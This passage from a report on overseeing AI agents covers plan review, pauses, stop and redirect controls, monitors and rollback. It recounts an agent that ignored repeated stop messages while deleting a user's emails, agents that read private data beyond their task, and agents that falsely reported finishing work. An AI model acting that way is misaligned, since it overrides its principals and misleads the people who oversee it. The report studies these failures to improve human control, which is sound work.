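Reviewing a plan lets a person decide about a particular task rather than about whole categories of action. In plan mode, a coding agent reads the project, describes the changes it would make, and waits for approval. A few pages can cover hundreds of actions, and the person reviews them before anything has changed. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

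These rates suggest that people engage more with plans, but they don't show that people review plans thirteen times as well or find the mistakes that matter. A rejection rate depends on how many proposals are bad, how many of those the reviewer catches, and how many good ones the reviewer turns down. If half of all plans were bad, and reviewers caught 78% of those and accepted every good one, they would reject 39% of plans. They would also reject 39% if only 10% of plans were bad, and they caught 30% of those and turned down 40% of the good ones. People may also reject a plan just to change one step, which is an ordinary part of working something out together.

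Some people skim plans too. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or moving straight past them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the finished code line by line.

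Felder and colleagues then had 16 developers each plan two features for a bookmark manager. They used the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for one feature and a new tool, Waypoint, for the other. Waypoint displays the agent's assumptions separately and lets the reviewer comment on or reject each one. Review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. With Waypoint, reviewers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 without it, and corrected or added to the software's requirements 15 times, compared with 7.

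After the developers approved the 32 plans, agents carried them all out without supervision. Felder and colleagues checked whether the agents kept to the commitments that reviewers had added. Agents followed 11 of 18 in the ordinary plan mode and 31 of 33 with Waypoint. The numbers are small, and Waypoint also told the agent to record evidence that it had met each criterion, so the difference can't all be attributed to better review. Still, seven broken commitments out of 18 is a lot for plans that a person has formally approved.

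All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests, as did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan, so the tests couldn't show whether planning had improved the result. The tests also missed serious omissions. One program passed even though the agent had stopped after the server side and never built the planned web and mobile parts.

Approving a plan therefore can't replace limits that apply while the agent works. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep such limits in place when the agent changes its plan. Otherwise, an agent could treat approval of a plan to edit two files as permission to reorganise the whole project.

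### The agent's first edit

Another natural place to pause is just before a coding agent first changes the source code. By then it has usually done most of its investigation. Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PAUSE*, examined 500 recorded runs and found that the first edit came a median of 60% of the way through. Software can recognise this moment from the action type and file name, so nobody has to judge when to step in.

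Their system, PAUSE, blocks the agent's first edit and sends the record of its work so far to a second AI model. That model writes one repair plan, and the agent carries on with the plan added to its instructions. The share of tasks solved rose from 50.2% to 65.0% on 500 repair tasks in Python, and from 28.3% to 43.0% on 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The second model cost about five cents per Python task. A rival method that repeatedly reviewed the agent's work spent almost nine times as much on reviews and solved 67.6% of the Python tasks, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from PAUSE's 65.0%.

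This is encouraging evidence that one well-placed pause can replace many, but the adviser in these experiments was a much stronger model than the agent, not a person. Patel and colleagues also restarted 223 failed runs from a point just before the first edit. Of these, 9 succeeded when the agent simply continued, 12 when it received a plan from its own model, and 79 when it received a plan from the stronger model. So nearly all of the benefit came from good advice rather than from the pause itself.

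Bad advice made agents fail more often. When Patel and colleagues restarted 178 runs that had originally succeeded, 10 failed without a new plan and 26 failed with plans from a weaker adviser. A hurried person who sends an agent in the wrong direction could presumably do the same harm.

The evidence for pausing at exactly the first edit is also fairly thin. In a comparison on 161 failed runs, pausing there rescued 56, while pausing after 20% of the actions rescued 43 and pausing after 90% rescued 50. This order makes sense if the adviser needs some evidence but shouldn't arrive too late. However, none of the differences was statistically significant, so the best argument for the first edit is that it is easy to detect.

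PAUSE can still miss file changes, because it detects edits made with the agent's file editor but not those made by running a command. Patel and colleagues think this helps explain why the gain was only 6.0 points in one of the three harnesses they tried. Any pause triggered by a specific tool will miss changes the agent makes another way.

### Actions that can't be undone

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends always requiring approval for irreversible actions and generally not for reversible ones. A programmer can usually undo an edit to source code, for example, but can't unsend an email that the recipient has read. The guide also advises more scrutiny when an action is new, is expensive or affects other people. Reversibility is often a matter of degree, but the simple rule is easy to state and to build into a harness.

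But applying it strictly would defeat the purpose of the secretary agent. Most of the agent's job is sending emails, so the group leader would be back to approving dozens of messages an hour. She would also see them one by one, which is how she missed the refusals to students.

The rule also allows some actions it shouldn't. The guide lists reading files as reversible because reading doesn't change them. But two of the overreaches in Yan's experiment were reading bank transactions and private messages, and once an agent has passed on what it read to its provider or anyone else, a person can't undo the disclosure.

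Sorting actions by how much harm they could do seems better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests allowing low-risk actions, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some. It presents this as an idea for future studies to test. The secretary agent could then confirm a meeting by itself, but would have to ask before declining a student and could never send out a manuscript.

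### Questions the agent asks

An agent can also give a person a chance to step in by asking a question. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask for clarification where appropriate. In the Claude Code figures, agents already stop to ask more often than people interrupt them.

*A2H* (2026), a proposed standard for how agents should contact people, has the agent ask a person when its confidence in the next action falls below a set level, when the action would have irreversible effects, or when it is stuck in a loop or has used up its steps. The agent must then explain why it stopped, what has happened so far and what it needs from the person. This explanation matters because someone who was doing other work has to understand the situation before giving a useful answer.

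A low-confidence trigger doesn't catch mistakes that the agent makes confidently. The secretary agent had no reason to doubt any of its refusals, so it would never have asked about the students. Questions from the agent are a useful addition to the triggers that the principal has set, but a poor substitute for them.

Asking also takes up human attention, which several agents may need at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that lacks information and can either search for it or ask a person. If the agent has no other work, the best policy depends on how many searches have already failed. If it has other work, asking sooner may be better, presumably because the agent can keep busy while it waits. Asking sooner is efficient for the agent but demands more of the person. In the model, the agent can also withdraw an unanswered question, which would spare people from answering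 questions that no longer matter.

### When a pause is worth its cost

All of these choices involve the same trade-off. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a mid-task question as a case of the value of information, a decision-theory idea from the 1950s and 1960s. An interruption is worthwhile only if what it reveals is likely to improve the outcome enough to outweigh the disruption.

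For a pause that is meant to prevent harm, this gives a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the action would cause harm, L the loss if it does, d the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and c the cost of the pause. Without a pause, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reviewer stops a share d of the harm, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the principal also pays c. The pause is worth its cost when

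p × d × L > c

Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance (p) of causing a $10,000 loss (L), and a pause to review it costs $1 (c), or about a minute of someone's time at $60 an hour. These values are illustrative, but the detection rates (d) come from Anthropic's experiment with the professional testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 13.6%, the pause is worth 0.001 × 0.136 × $10,000 = $1.36, slightly more than it costs. At 5%, it is worth only $0.50, so the principal would do better without it. With these numbers, a reviewer has to catch at least 10% of harmful actions to justify the pause.

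| Situation | p | d | L | Value of a $1 pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reviewer | 0.001 | 0.136 | $10,000 | $1.36 |
| Reviewer after 50 or more prompts | 0.001 | 0.05 | $10,000 | $0.50 |
| Average reviewer, after an automated check | 0.00011 | 0.05 | $10,000 | $0.06 |
| Fresh reviewer, riskier actions only | 0.01 | 0.17 | $10,000 | $17.00 |

The third row assumes that an automated check has already stopped 89% of the harmful actions, as auto mode did in the experiment. Few harmful actions remain, and the testers caught only about 5% of those the check had missed. A prompt for every action that passes the check would therefore be worth about six cents, which hardly justifies the effort of answering it. The last row assumes that the principal has kept prompts for actions ten times as dangerous and sees few enough prompts to catch 17% of the harmful actions, the testers' rate early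 in a session.

The rule treats each pause separately, but pauses affect one another. If people stop reading after many prompts, each extra prompt lowers d for later ones. A prompt that looks worth $1.36 by itself may therefore cost more than it brings in. Reviewers also sometimes reject good actions, and c should include that cost.

A pause that is worth its cost can still be inadequate. If the possible loss were $10 million, even the tired reviewer's pause would be worth $500, but 95% of the harmful actions would still get through. In that case it makes more sense to take away the agent's access than to rely on a reviewer's attention.

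Under this rule, the group leader shouldn't review the secretary agent's refusals one by one, because each does almost no harm and p × L is tiny. But reviewing a whole week's refusals together can be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they contain a pattern that would do $1,000 worth of harm if it continued, and that she would notice it half the time. A review is then worth $25, while the fifteen minutes it takes cost $15 at $60 an hour. These figures are also invented, and it is hard to put a price on a student's supervision.

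### Cases nobody foresaw

An obvious objection to anticipatory oversight is that nobody can foresee everything. A principal who could list every situation her agent will meet would hardly need an agent with judgement. Baum and colleagues agree, and say they aren't aiming for a complete agenda. The principal writes down what she can, adds reasons the agent can apply to new cases, and has it hand over decisions when it is unsure or the case is unfamiliar. Inspection then shows what she left out.

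This is a good answer for small, repeated harms. A week of refused meetings is unfortunate, but the leader can apologise, see the students and change the agenda. It is much weaker for harms that happen once and can't be repaired, because people learn what to change only when the damage is done. The escalation triggers help only if the agent recognises that a case is unusual, and an agent can miss that just as a person can.

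So the two kinds of control cover different failures. Repeated inspection and revision can deal with patterns that no one predicted, as long as the early instances are bearable. Firm limits and pauses before a few drastic actions have to deal with the rest, and the principal can set these without predicting how things will go wrong. For example, she can forbid the agent to send manuscripts without imagining every way one could reach the wrong person.

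### Control on paper

Another objection is that a written agenda may only look like control. An organisation can produce a careful document, hold regular inspections and file the records without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre. They reply that their requirements at least make it possible to distinguish it from real control, because a real agenda contains reasons and not just boxes to tick, and a real inspection compares whole trajectories with those reasons. They also hold that the principal must answer for the harm whether or not she completed the paperwork, which makes an empty procedure less attractive. They admit that oversight theatre could still happen under their requirements.

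The experiments suggest that the worry is justified. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under all three arrangements, although those who had written rules blocked the fewest overreaches. In the study by Felder and colleagues, developers who used Waypoint felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan. Yet they showed no statistically significant advantage on a short quiz about the project and the plan they had just approved. Their confidence may still have been reasonable, since the agents did follow those plans more closely. But the developers never saw that result, so it can't explain their confidence.

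A principal should therefore judge an agenda by changing something in it and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes too, rather than by how much in control it makes her feel. If the group leader raises the priority of students and the refusals continue, her agenda isn't controlling them. She could run this test on simulated messages before any real student gets a reply.

### When deployment should wait

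Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight, and current systems can't provide an agenda that is expressible, inspectable and changeable, organisations should postpone using those agents until the systems can. They think current systems probably fall short. Their evidence includes a live test in which some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed that they hadn't. Relying on such reports would mislead an inspector about what the agents had done.

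This limits how far people can control agents without slowing them down. Anticipatory oversight is meant to let an agent work at full speed between inspections, but that is acceptable only if the inspections would find what went wrong. If they wouldn't, harm builds up faster when the agent runs at full speed.

The conclusion applies to high-risk systems, which excludes much everyday work. A coding agent can do useful work under a fairly poor agenda if it works on a copy of the project and a person reads the result before release. The secretary agent is a harder case because its mistakes reach other people immediately. Its principal can still use it in part, letting it answer routine mail but only draft refusals to students until she has inspected the drafts for a few weeks and seen how it handles them.

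## Can a running agent be stopped or redirected?

A principal writes an agenda before a run and inspects the results after it, but some mistakes need action while the agent is still working. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had to deal with such a mistake by an agent she had told to "confirm before acting". The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that, according to Krebs on Security (2026), runs on the user's computer and connects to chat apps such as WhatsApp.

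Yue had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she explains that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness summarises the older part of a conversation to make room for more. The instruction to wait was lost, and the agent started deleting emails.

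At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the computer. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she couldn't stop the agent until she had "killed all the processes on the host". It is unclear how many emails she lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete them.

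Attention wasn't the problem here. Yue saw what was happening, knew what she wanted and told the agent to stop three times.

### The words that would have worked

OpenClaw had an emergency stop. The old code, shown in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, treated a message as an order to stop only if the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". Case didn't matter, so "STOP" by itself would have counted. If Yue's version had the same list, none of her messages matched it, and the harness would have handled them as ordinary conversation.

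The change added 14 phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything". Its tests still treated "do not do that" as conversation, but the next beta version made that phrase a stop command too, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026). Neither document mentions Yue, but the new phrases match three of her four messages, so the connection seems very likely.

The phrase still has to be the entire message, because people also use "stop" in ordinary instructions, such as "stop when you reach last year's emails". But this means someone in a panic has to think of the right words.

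### Three kinds of stop

Yue tried to stop the agent in two different ways, by sending messages and by running to the computer. She could also have revoked its access to her mailbox.

| Kind of stop | The action under way | Other agents it has started |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | Usually finishes | Continue, unless the first agent stops them |
| An end to the running process | Stops if the harness can cancel it, but not if another system has already accepted the request | Stop if the harness passes the order on |
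| Withdrawal of access rights | Goes through if the service has already accepted it, but later requests fail | Lose access if they use the same credentials |

**A message** stops or redirects an agent only if the model reads it and complies. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a request to stop in ordinary language doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. The proper stop commands take a separate route and report what happened.

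**Ending the process** doesn't need the model's agreement, because the harness simply stops calling it. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that stopping a whole session first cancels any waiting messages, since one of them could otherwise start new work in a half-stopped session. The command then stops any agents that the main agent has started, and any that those have started, which OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* calls a "cascade stop". Cloudflare's *sub agents* describes the same arrangement in that company's software for building agents.

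Killing everything on the computer, as Yue did, is a cruder way to end the process, and the effect may not last. Current versions of OpenClaw automatically resume recently interrupted sub-agents after a restart, which helps after a power cut but not when the user meant to stop them.

**Withdrawing access** leaves the agent running but makes its requests fail. OpenClaw fixes a run's configured permissions when the run begins, so a principal who tightens them in the settings mid-run affects only the next run. Cancelling the agent's access at the email service would usually work sooner. But the agent could still use any other access it had, and might look for another way to finish the job.

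### Halt, finish or reverse?

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and identifies two ways an interface can give control back to a person. **Interruption** lets the user pause or stop the agent at any point. **Takeover** lets the user do part of the work directly. For example, a user of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, can take over the browser.

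Stopping or redirecting a running agent requires a rule for actions already in progress. The system can abort them immediately, finish the current step, or reverse what the agent has done.

Stopping an agent immediately makes sense when every second adds to the harm, as it did for Yue. But stopping partway through a task can leave things worse than either finishing it or never starting. For example, an agent that has taken money from one account and hasn't yet paid it into another shouldn't stop at that point.

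Finishing the step avoids this problem, but a step can be very large. If the loop that Yue's agent announced ran inside a single tool call, finishing the step would have meant emptying the inbox. Reversal is the most attractive choice where it is possible, but some effects leave no earlier state to restore.

OpenClaw now combines the first two approaches. A new message normally waits for the running tool to finish, but the user can click "Send now" to interrupt the tool if it can stop safely. If it can't, the interface shows why the message has to wait. If the user interrupts the agent while it is waiting for a command it started in the background, the command keeps running, and the harness gives the model instructions for stopping it. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a simpler coding agent that lets the user cancel a running command.

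Feng and colleagues want regulators to require interruption and takeover controls, because developers might otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure. They also want outside evaluators to check that these controls work as expected. The second proposal seems at least as important as the first, since OpenClaw had a stop function, but an inspector who confirmed only that it existed would not have learned whether it worked.

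### Six ways to intervene

A person or an automated system can also intervene without stopping the agent altogether. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes six forms of intervention for companies that run agents on their own systems. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to an email agent like Yue's.

| Form | What happens | Example |
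|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits until some question is resolved or time runs out | Hold a mass deletion while the system rechecks the agent's authority |
| Escalate | A person or a more senior agent decides | Send the owner the list of emails to approve |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer rights | Let it read and suggest, but not delete |
| Modify | The system rewrites the action before it takes effect | Archive the emails instead |
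| Defer | The action goes ahead only if a condition holds by a deadline | Delete only after a backup has finished |
| Rollback | The agent returns to an earlier checkpoint, and the system offsets what it has done since | Restore the emails from the bin |

Narrowing the agent's authority would have suited Yue best, because she still wanted the suggestions. In Tallam's design, an agent has only the rights shared by every link in its chain of delegation, so when the first agent loses a right, every agent acting under it loses that right too.

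Tallam identifies seven points at which a system could intervene: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, chooses a tool, fills in the details, carries out the action, or receives the result, and when the system seals the record. Most existing systems check just before the action takes effect, the last chance to prevent it rather than repair its effects. But by then the system has little information about the agent's goal. More of that context is available at the planning stage, but most agent software offers no easy way to intervene then.

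Tallam argues that the six forms cover every intervention such a system needs because they account for all the patterns seen in working systems and described in recent research, but says this is "not a formal proof". They cover a permanent stop only if it counts as a pause that never ends. Takeover fits less easily, because escalation brings in a person who is supposed to answer with one of the same six forms, and none of them involves doing the job oneself. Pausing and deferring also overlap a lot, so the list is more useful as a set of options than as a theory.

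The added delay could be very small. In Tallam's test implementation, the core of the system took under ten microseconds per decision, not counting any time spent waiting for a person. Nobody has yet tested the whole design with live agents.

### How a new instruction gets through

Redirection means changing a running agent's goal or constraints without starting the task again. The model can't take in a new instruction while a tool is running, because it receives text only when the harness calls it. The instruction therefore has to wait for the next safe decision point. OpenClaw's own harness currently works like this:

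1. The model requests one or more tool calls.
2. The harness starts the first call without checking for new messages.
3. If the calls run one after another, the harness checks for messages before each later call. When it finds one, it skips the remaining calls. If the calls run together, they all finish.
4. The harness adds the message after the results of the calls, and marks any skipped call as skipped.
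5. The model receives the results and the message together and decides what to do next.

The decision point is safe in the sense that no call is half finished and the model has a recorded outcome for every request. In an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness completed the whole batch of calls before passing the message to the model. Skipping the later calls makes redirection faster, but the first call still runs even if a message to stop it is already waiting.

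The wait has no fixed limit. A message stays in the queue even if a tool runs for longer than two minutes, and a sign that the message was sent doesn't mean the model has received it. In two of OpenClaw's four message modes, a new message waits until the entire run is over. In another, it ends the run immediately and starts a new one. "Stop deleting" could take effect at once or only after the agent has deleted the last email, depending on a setting the user may have forgotten.

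Developers are shortening these waits. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) for a September version, users with a supported connection can correct OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it finishes responding.

When several people share an agent, someone also has to decide who may redirect it. By default, a second person's message can join a run that the first person started, and the run keeps the first person's permissions. The second person can therefore steer the agent into actions that their own permissions wouldn't allow. An administrator can turn this off so that the message waits for a separate run.

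### A definition of steerability

Researchers who want to compare agents need a measure of how well they take direction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, propose one. They divide an agent's trajectory into segments, each with a control point where a person could change its course, such as a choice between two designs. They then define steerability as

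S(H, C) = E[sim(τ′, τ*)]

H is the user and C is the agent. τ′ is the trajectory the agent follows after the user intervenes at a control point. τ* is a reference trajectory that shows the change the user intended, and sim measures how similar τ′ and τ* are. E is the average over control points and interventions. If an agent's similarity scores after three interventions were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, its steerability would be 0.7.

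An agent could score perfectly on this measure while giving a person almost no chances to intervene. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, which compares the agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration. An agent that asks what colour a button should be but never which database to use would score badly on this second measure.

The main formula depends heavily on how one measures similarity. An agent could lose points for following the new instruction well but in a way the reference doesn't contain. Another agent could match the reference in 19 of 20 steps, delete a customer database in the other, and still score 95% on a simple count of matching steps. It would be better to record separately whether the agent ever broke a serious prohibition.

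### Changing the request halfway through

InterruptBench takes a simpler approach and checks whether the agent completes the revised task. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built it from 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. They let each agent work on an initial request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, interrupted it with a message from the user after 60% of those actions, and let the agent continue.

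Each message added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request, or withdrew a detail. For example, a shopper might ask for the cheapest kettle and then add that it has to be red. All the messages were necessary, so an agent that ignored one should get the wrong answer.

The table gives approximate results for added requirements. The middle column shows how often agents met the final request without receiving the message, and the right-hand column shows how often they met it within 30 actions after receiving the message.

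| Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% | 23% |

All six models used the new information, and most of the successes came within about ten actions. The message turned a success into a failure in only one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model.

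Still, even the best model failed nearly half the time. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the interruption. The comparison runs never received the message, so they don't show how an agent would do if it had the full request from the start. Some of these tasks may simply have been too difficult for the models.

Corrections made the most difference. Without a correction, most models almost never met the final request, while Opus 4.5's success rate passed 50% within about 15 actions of receiving one. Telling agents that a detail had been withdrawn made the least difference, because they often reached the right result anyway.

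The message mostly led the models to write more text rather than take more actions. When it added a requirement, Haiku 4.5 wrote about 1,700 more tokens (pieces of words) per task on average but took almost exactly the same number of actions. The models tended to write the most extra text on tasks they failed both with and without the message, which suggests a lot of fruitless replanning.

Developers have since released much stronger models, so these success rates are out of date. Opus 4.5 wrote the interruption messages, which may have helped it a little, although the researchers checked them by hand. A more lasting limitation is that the new information never invalidated work the agent had already done. InterruptBench doesn't test abandoning a task, which Yue's agent had to do.

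### Interrupting a model's reasoning

Many models write out a long chain of reasoning before they act or answer, and a user may want to interrupt that reasoning too. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models at several points in their reasoning on mathematics and programming problems. They then told the model to answer immediately, asked it to hurry, or gave it new information about the problem.

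Models told to answer immediately often kept reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times longer. When asked to hurry, some models stopped reasoning altogether and gave a wrong answer. These cases accounted for over 90% of the new errors when the request to hurry came 30% of the way through.

New information caused the largest losses, reducing accuracy by up to 60% when it arrived late in the reasoning. In most of these errors, the model failed to check the update and work it into its solution. Adding brief guidance fixed this on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced it on harder ones. The harness can therefore improve redirection by changing how it presents a new instruction, at least on fairly easy tasks.

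The tests used single questions without tools, and nearly all the models were ones anyone can download. The companies behind closed models didn't let outside researchers interrupt the models' reasoning. The results may not apply to the agents most people use, but they are a reason to correct an agent early if possible.

### Correction without a person

Software can also monitor a running agent and redirect it automatically. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a system for agents that repair software. Its monitor examines each step after the agent proposes it and before it runs. The monitor uses fixed rules instead of a language model to look for ten signs of trouble, such as repeating steps without making progress, spending too long in one phase or submitting a repair without testing it.

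When the monitor finds a serious problem, it blocks the step and sends the agent advice. For milder problems, it lets the step go ahead and adds advice for the next one. The advice is either a standard message or a suggestion from a stronger AI model.

Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan with three agent models on two sets of repair tasks. The share of tasks solved rose by 5.0 to 15.2 percentage points (9.9 on average), and each task cost about eight cents more. On the harder set, they also tested a version in which the same advisers intervened every five steps, whether or not anything was wrong. This version solved fewer tasks with all three models.

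| Agent model | Alone | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

This suggests that the timing of advice matters as well as its quality. In one run with scheduled advice, the agent had just opened the faulty code when the adviser told it to keep exploring. By the time the adviser recommended a repair, the agent had already decided to finish without making one.

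LivePlan appeals to a principal because routine corrections need no human attention. But its rules describe what good repair work usually looks like, not what a particular principal wants. Yue's agent was making steady progress, without getting stuck or skipping steps, on a job that she hadn't approved. LivePlan also lets the agent continue after a set number of blocks in a row, so that a false alarm can't stall the work. This is reasonable for advice about software repairs, but an emergency stop can't work that way.

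### A stop that doesn't rely on the model

A message asking the model to stop can fail even if the model has no tendency to resist. The message may arrive in the middle of a long action, or the model may misunderstand it or lose it when its context is later compacted. An agent may also have a reason to continue, because stopping prevents it from completing its task. Even an agent with no wish to survive could resist stopping if it gives more weight to the unfinished task than to the request.

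After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and wrote that "It won't happen again". That promise offered little protection, since it was text in a conversation that the harness might later shorten. A rule in the harness that blocked every unapproved deletion would have survived compaction, because it wouldn't have depended on what stayed in the model's context.

A stop control outside the model creates its own security problem. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026), a security notice from March, people without permission to use someone's OpenClaw agent could trigger its stop words until a new version fixed the fault. A stranger who can stop an agent at will could leave a payment or a repair half finished. The harness therefore has to check who is giving the order, and the check has to be simple enough that it won't lock out the owner in an emergency.

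The model's cooperation is still useful because, unlike a forced stop, it lets the model finish a delicate step, stop the agents it has started and report what remains undone. A sensible arrangement would be to ask the model to stop first, then end the run automatically if it hasn't stopped within a few seconds. Even a few seconds may be too long for an action as destructive as deleting emails, so in that case the harness should cut off access immediately.

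The principal should also test the stop mechanism before relying on it, using the device they will have with them and a task as long as the real one. Yue tested her agent first, but her test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that caused the problem.

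## Which actions can be undone, and how does that limit control?

When Yue killed the processes on her computer, she prevented further deletions but couldn't bring back the emails already deleted. Repairing such damage requires rollback, which returns the agent's work, or the systems it changed, to an earlier state. If that state can't be restored exactly, a compensating action, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email, may offset the effect. Some effects can be neither reversed nor offset, so a principal can control them only before the agent acts.

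### Memory and the world

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish an agent's memory from its effects on the world. The memory is the text that the model works from, including the request, its own reasoning and the results of its tool calls. The harness can restore an earlier version of this text exactly by deleting everything after a chosen step, and the model then continues as if the later steps had never happened. But deleting the text doesn't reverse what the agent did in those steps, so if it bought a plane ticket, the payment still stands.

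Rewinding only an agent's memory can make things worse, because an agent with no record of buying a ticket may buy another. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model tends to write a slightly different request the second time, so the service doesn't recognise it as a duplicate. The harness needs a separate log of outside effects that remains intact when it cuts the conversation.

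Even an agent's memory is easy to restore only within a single conversation. Ding and colleagues survey agents that keep information between tasks. In these agents, one fact can end up in summaries, search indexes and learned skills, and deleting the original leaves those copies in place.

### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues divide actions into four classes:

- **No effect on the world:** the action only reads something, such as a list of flights, so there is nothing to undo.
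- **Reversible:** another action restores the earlier state exactly. Deleting a newly created file does this.
- **Compensable:** nothing restores the earlier state, but a further action can make the result acceptable. For example, the agent can cancel a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible:** no compensation exists, or it would cost too much. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of data that nobody had backed up.

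They call actions with no effect "idempotent", but that word usually describes an action that has the same result however many times it is repeated. Deleting a file is idempotent in that usual sense, so "no effect" is the safer term.

The reversibility ratio of a task, written ρ, is the share of the available tools that are safe in this sense:

ρ = (tools with no effect or a reversible effect) ÷ (all available tools)

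An agent with eight tools, two of them compensable and the rest safe, has a ratio of 0.75. A principal can calculate this before the agent starts. According to Zhai and colleagues, a low ratio means that changing the request halfway through will be expensive. They measure the expense of a particular change by its adaptation cost:

adaptation cost = cost of compensation + cost of discarded work

They propose returning to just before the earliest conflicting action, because going back further would discard more good work and going back less far would leave the conflict in place. When the user changes the request, the system checks the agent's actions in order for the first compensable or irreversible one that no longer fits. It reverses or compensates for everything from that action onwards, restores the agent's memory to the step before it, and lets the agent make a new plan.

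### A trip with a new date

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon on 12 May. After the agent has taken ten steps, the user changes the date to 13 May.

| Step | Class | What happens after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for flights on 12 May | No effect | Result stays in memory |
| 2. Search for hotels | No effect | Result stays in memory |
| 3. Check the visa rules | No effect | Result stays in memory |
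| 4. Draft an itinerary | Reversible | Draft stays |
| 5. Write a packing list | Reversible | List stays |
| 6. Add the trip to the user's calendar | Reversible | Entry stays |
| 7. Buy a ticket for 12 May | Compensable | System cancels the ticket for a $60 fee |
| 8. Draft an expense report | Reversible | System deletes the draft |
| 9. Email the host the arrival time | Compensable | System sends a correction |
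| 10. Look up trains from the airport | No effect | Nothing to undo, but the result is lost |

The ticket is the earliest conflict, so the agent resumes from the end of step 6. If the cancellation fee is $60, the correction costs $1 and each of the four discarded steps cost 50 cents, the adaptation cost is $60 + $1 + $2 = $63. Starting over would discard all ten steps and cost $66. The rule saves only $3 because the cancellation fee, which is most of the cost, applies either way.

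Zhai and colleagues argue that such costs come from the actions themselves, and that a better planner or more capable model cannot remove them afterwards. This is more or less true by definition, since a compensable action is one that costs something to offset. But planning can still affect the size of the cost. Their algorithm compensates before it makes a new plan, so it would cancel the ticket for $60 even if the airline would change the date for $30.

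### Testing the theory

The draft itinerary and the calendar entry now have the wrong date, but the rule ignores them because it checks only for compensable and irreversible conflicts. Zhai and colleagues assume that reversible actions don't restrict what the agent can do next. That is reasonable here, since the agent can easily correct a calendar. But the algorithm doesn't require this correction, and a user who trusts the old entry could go to the airport on the wrong day.

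The rule can also undo too much. The train times might be just as useful on 13 May, but the agent loses them because it looked them up after buying the ticket. If it had also bought travel insurance covering the whole month, the system would have cancelled that too. Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule has the lowest adaptation cost, provided that going back further never lowers the cost of compensation or waste. But the proof covers only rules that return to a single point and undo everything after it. A system that repaired individual steps might do better.

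The reversibility ratio has a more basic problem, because it counts the tools available to an agent, not the calls the agent makes. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. The travel agent above used eight tools, two of them compensable, so its ten actions should include at least 2.5 such actions, but they include only two. Ten more flight searches would have raised the predicted minimum to five without changing the actual number.

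The conclusion also assumes that agents call hard-to-undo tools at least as often as those tools' share of the toolbox would suggest. Many agents probably look things up far more often than they buy things. The paper's own test tasks break the assumption too, because their first hard-to-undo action comes at step 9, while the formula, with a ratio of 0.25, predicts at least 6.75 such actions by then. These actions also matter only if they conflict with the new request, so a low ratio is at most a rough warning.

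### The StreamBench experiment

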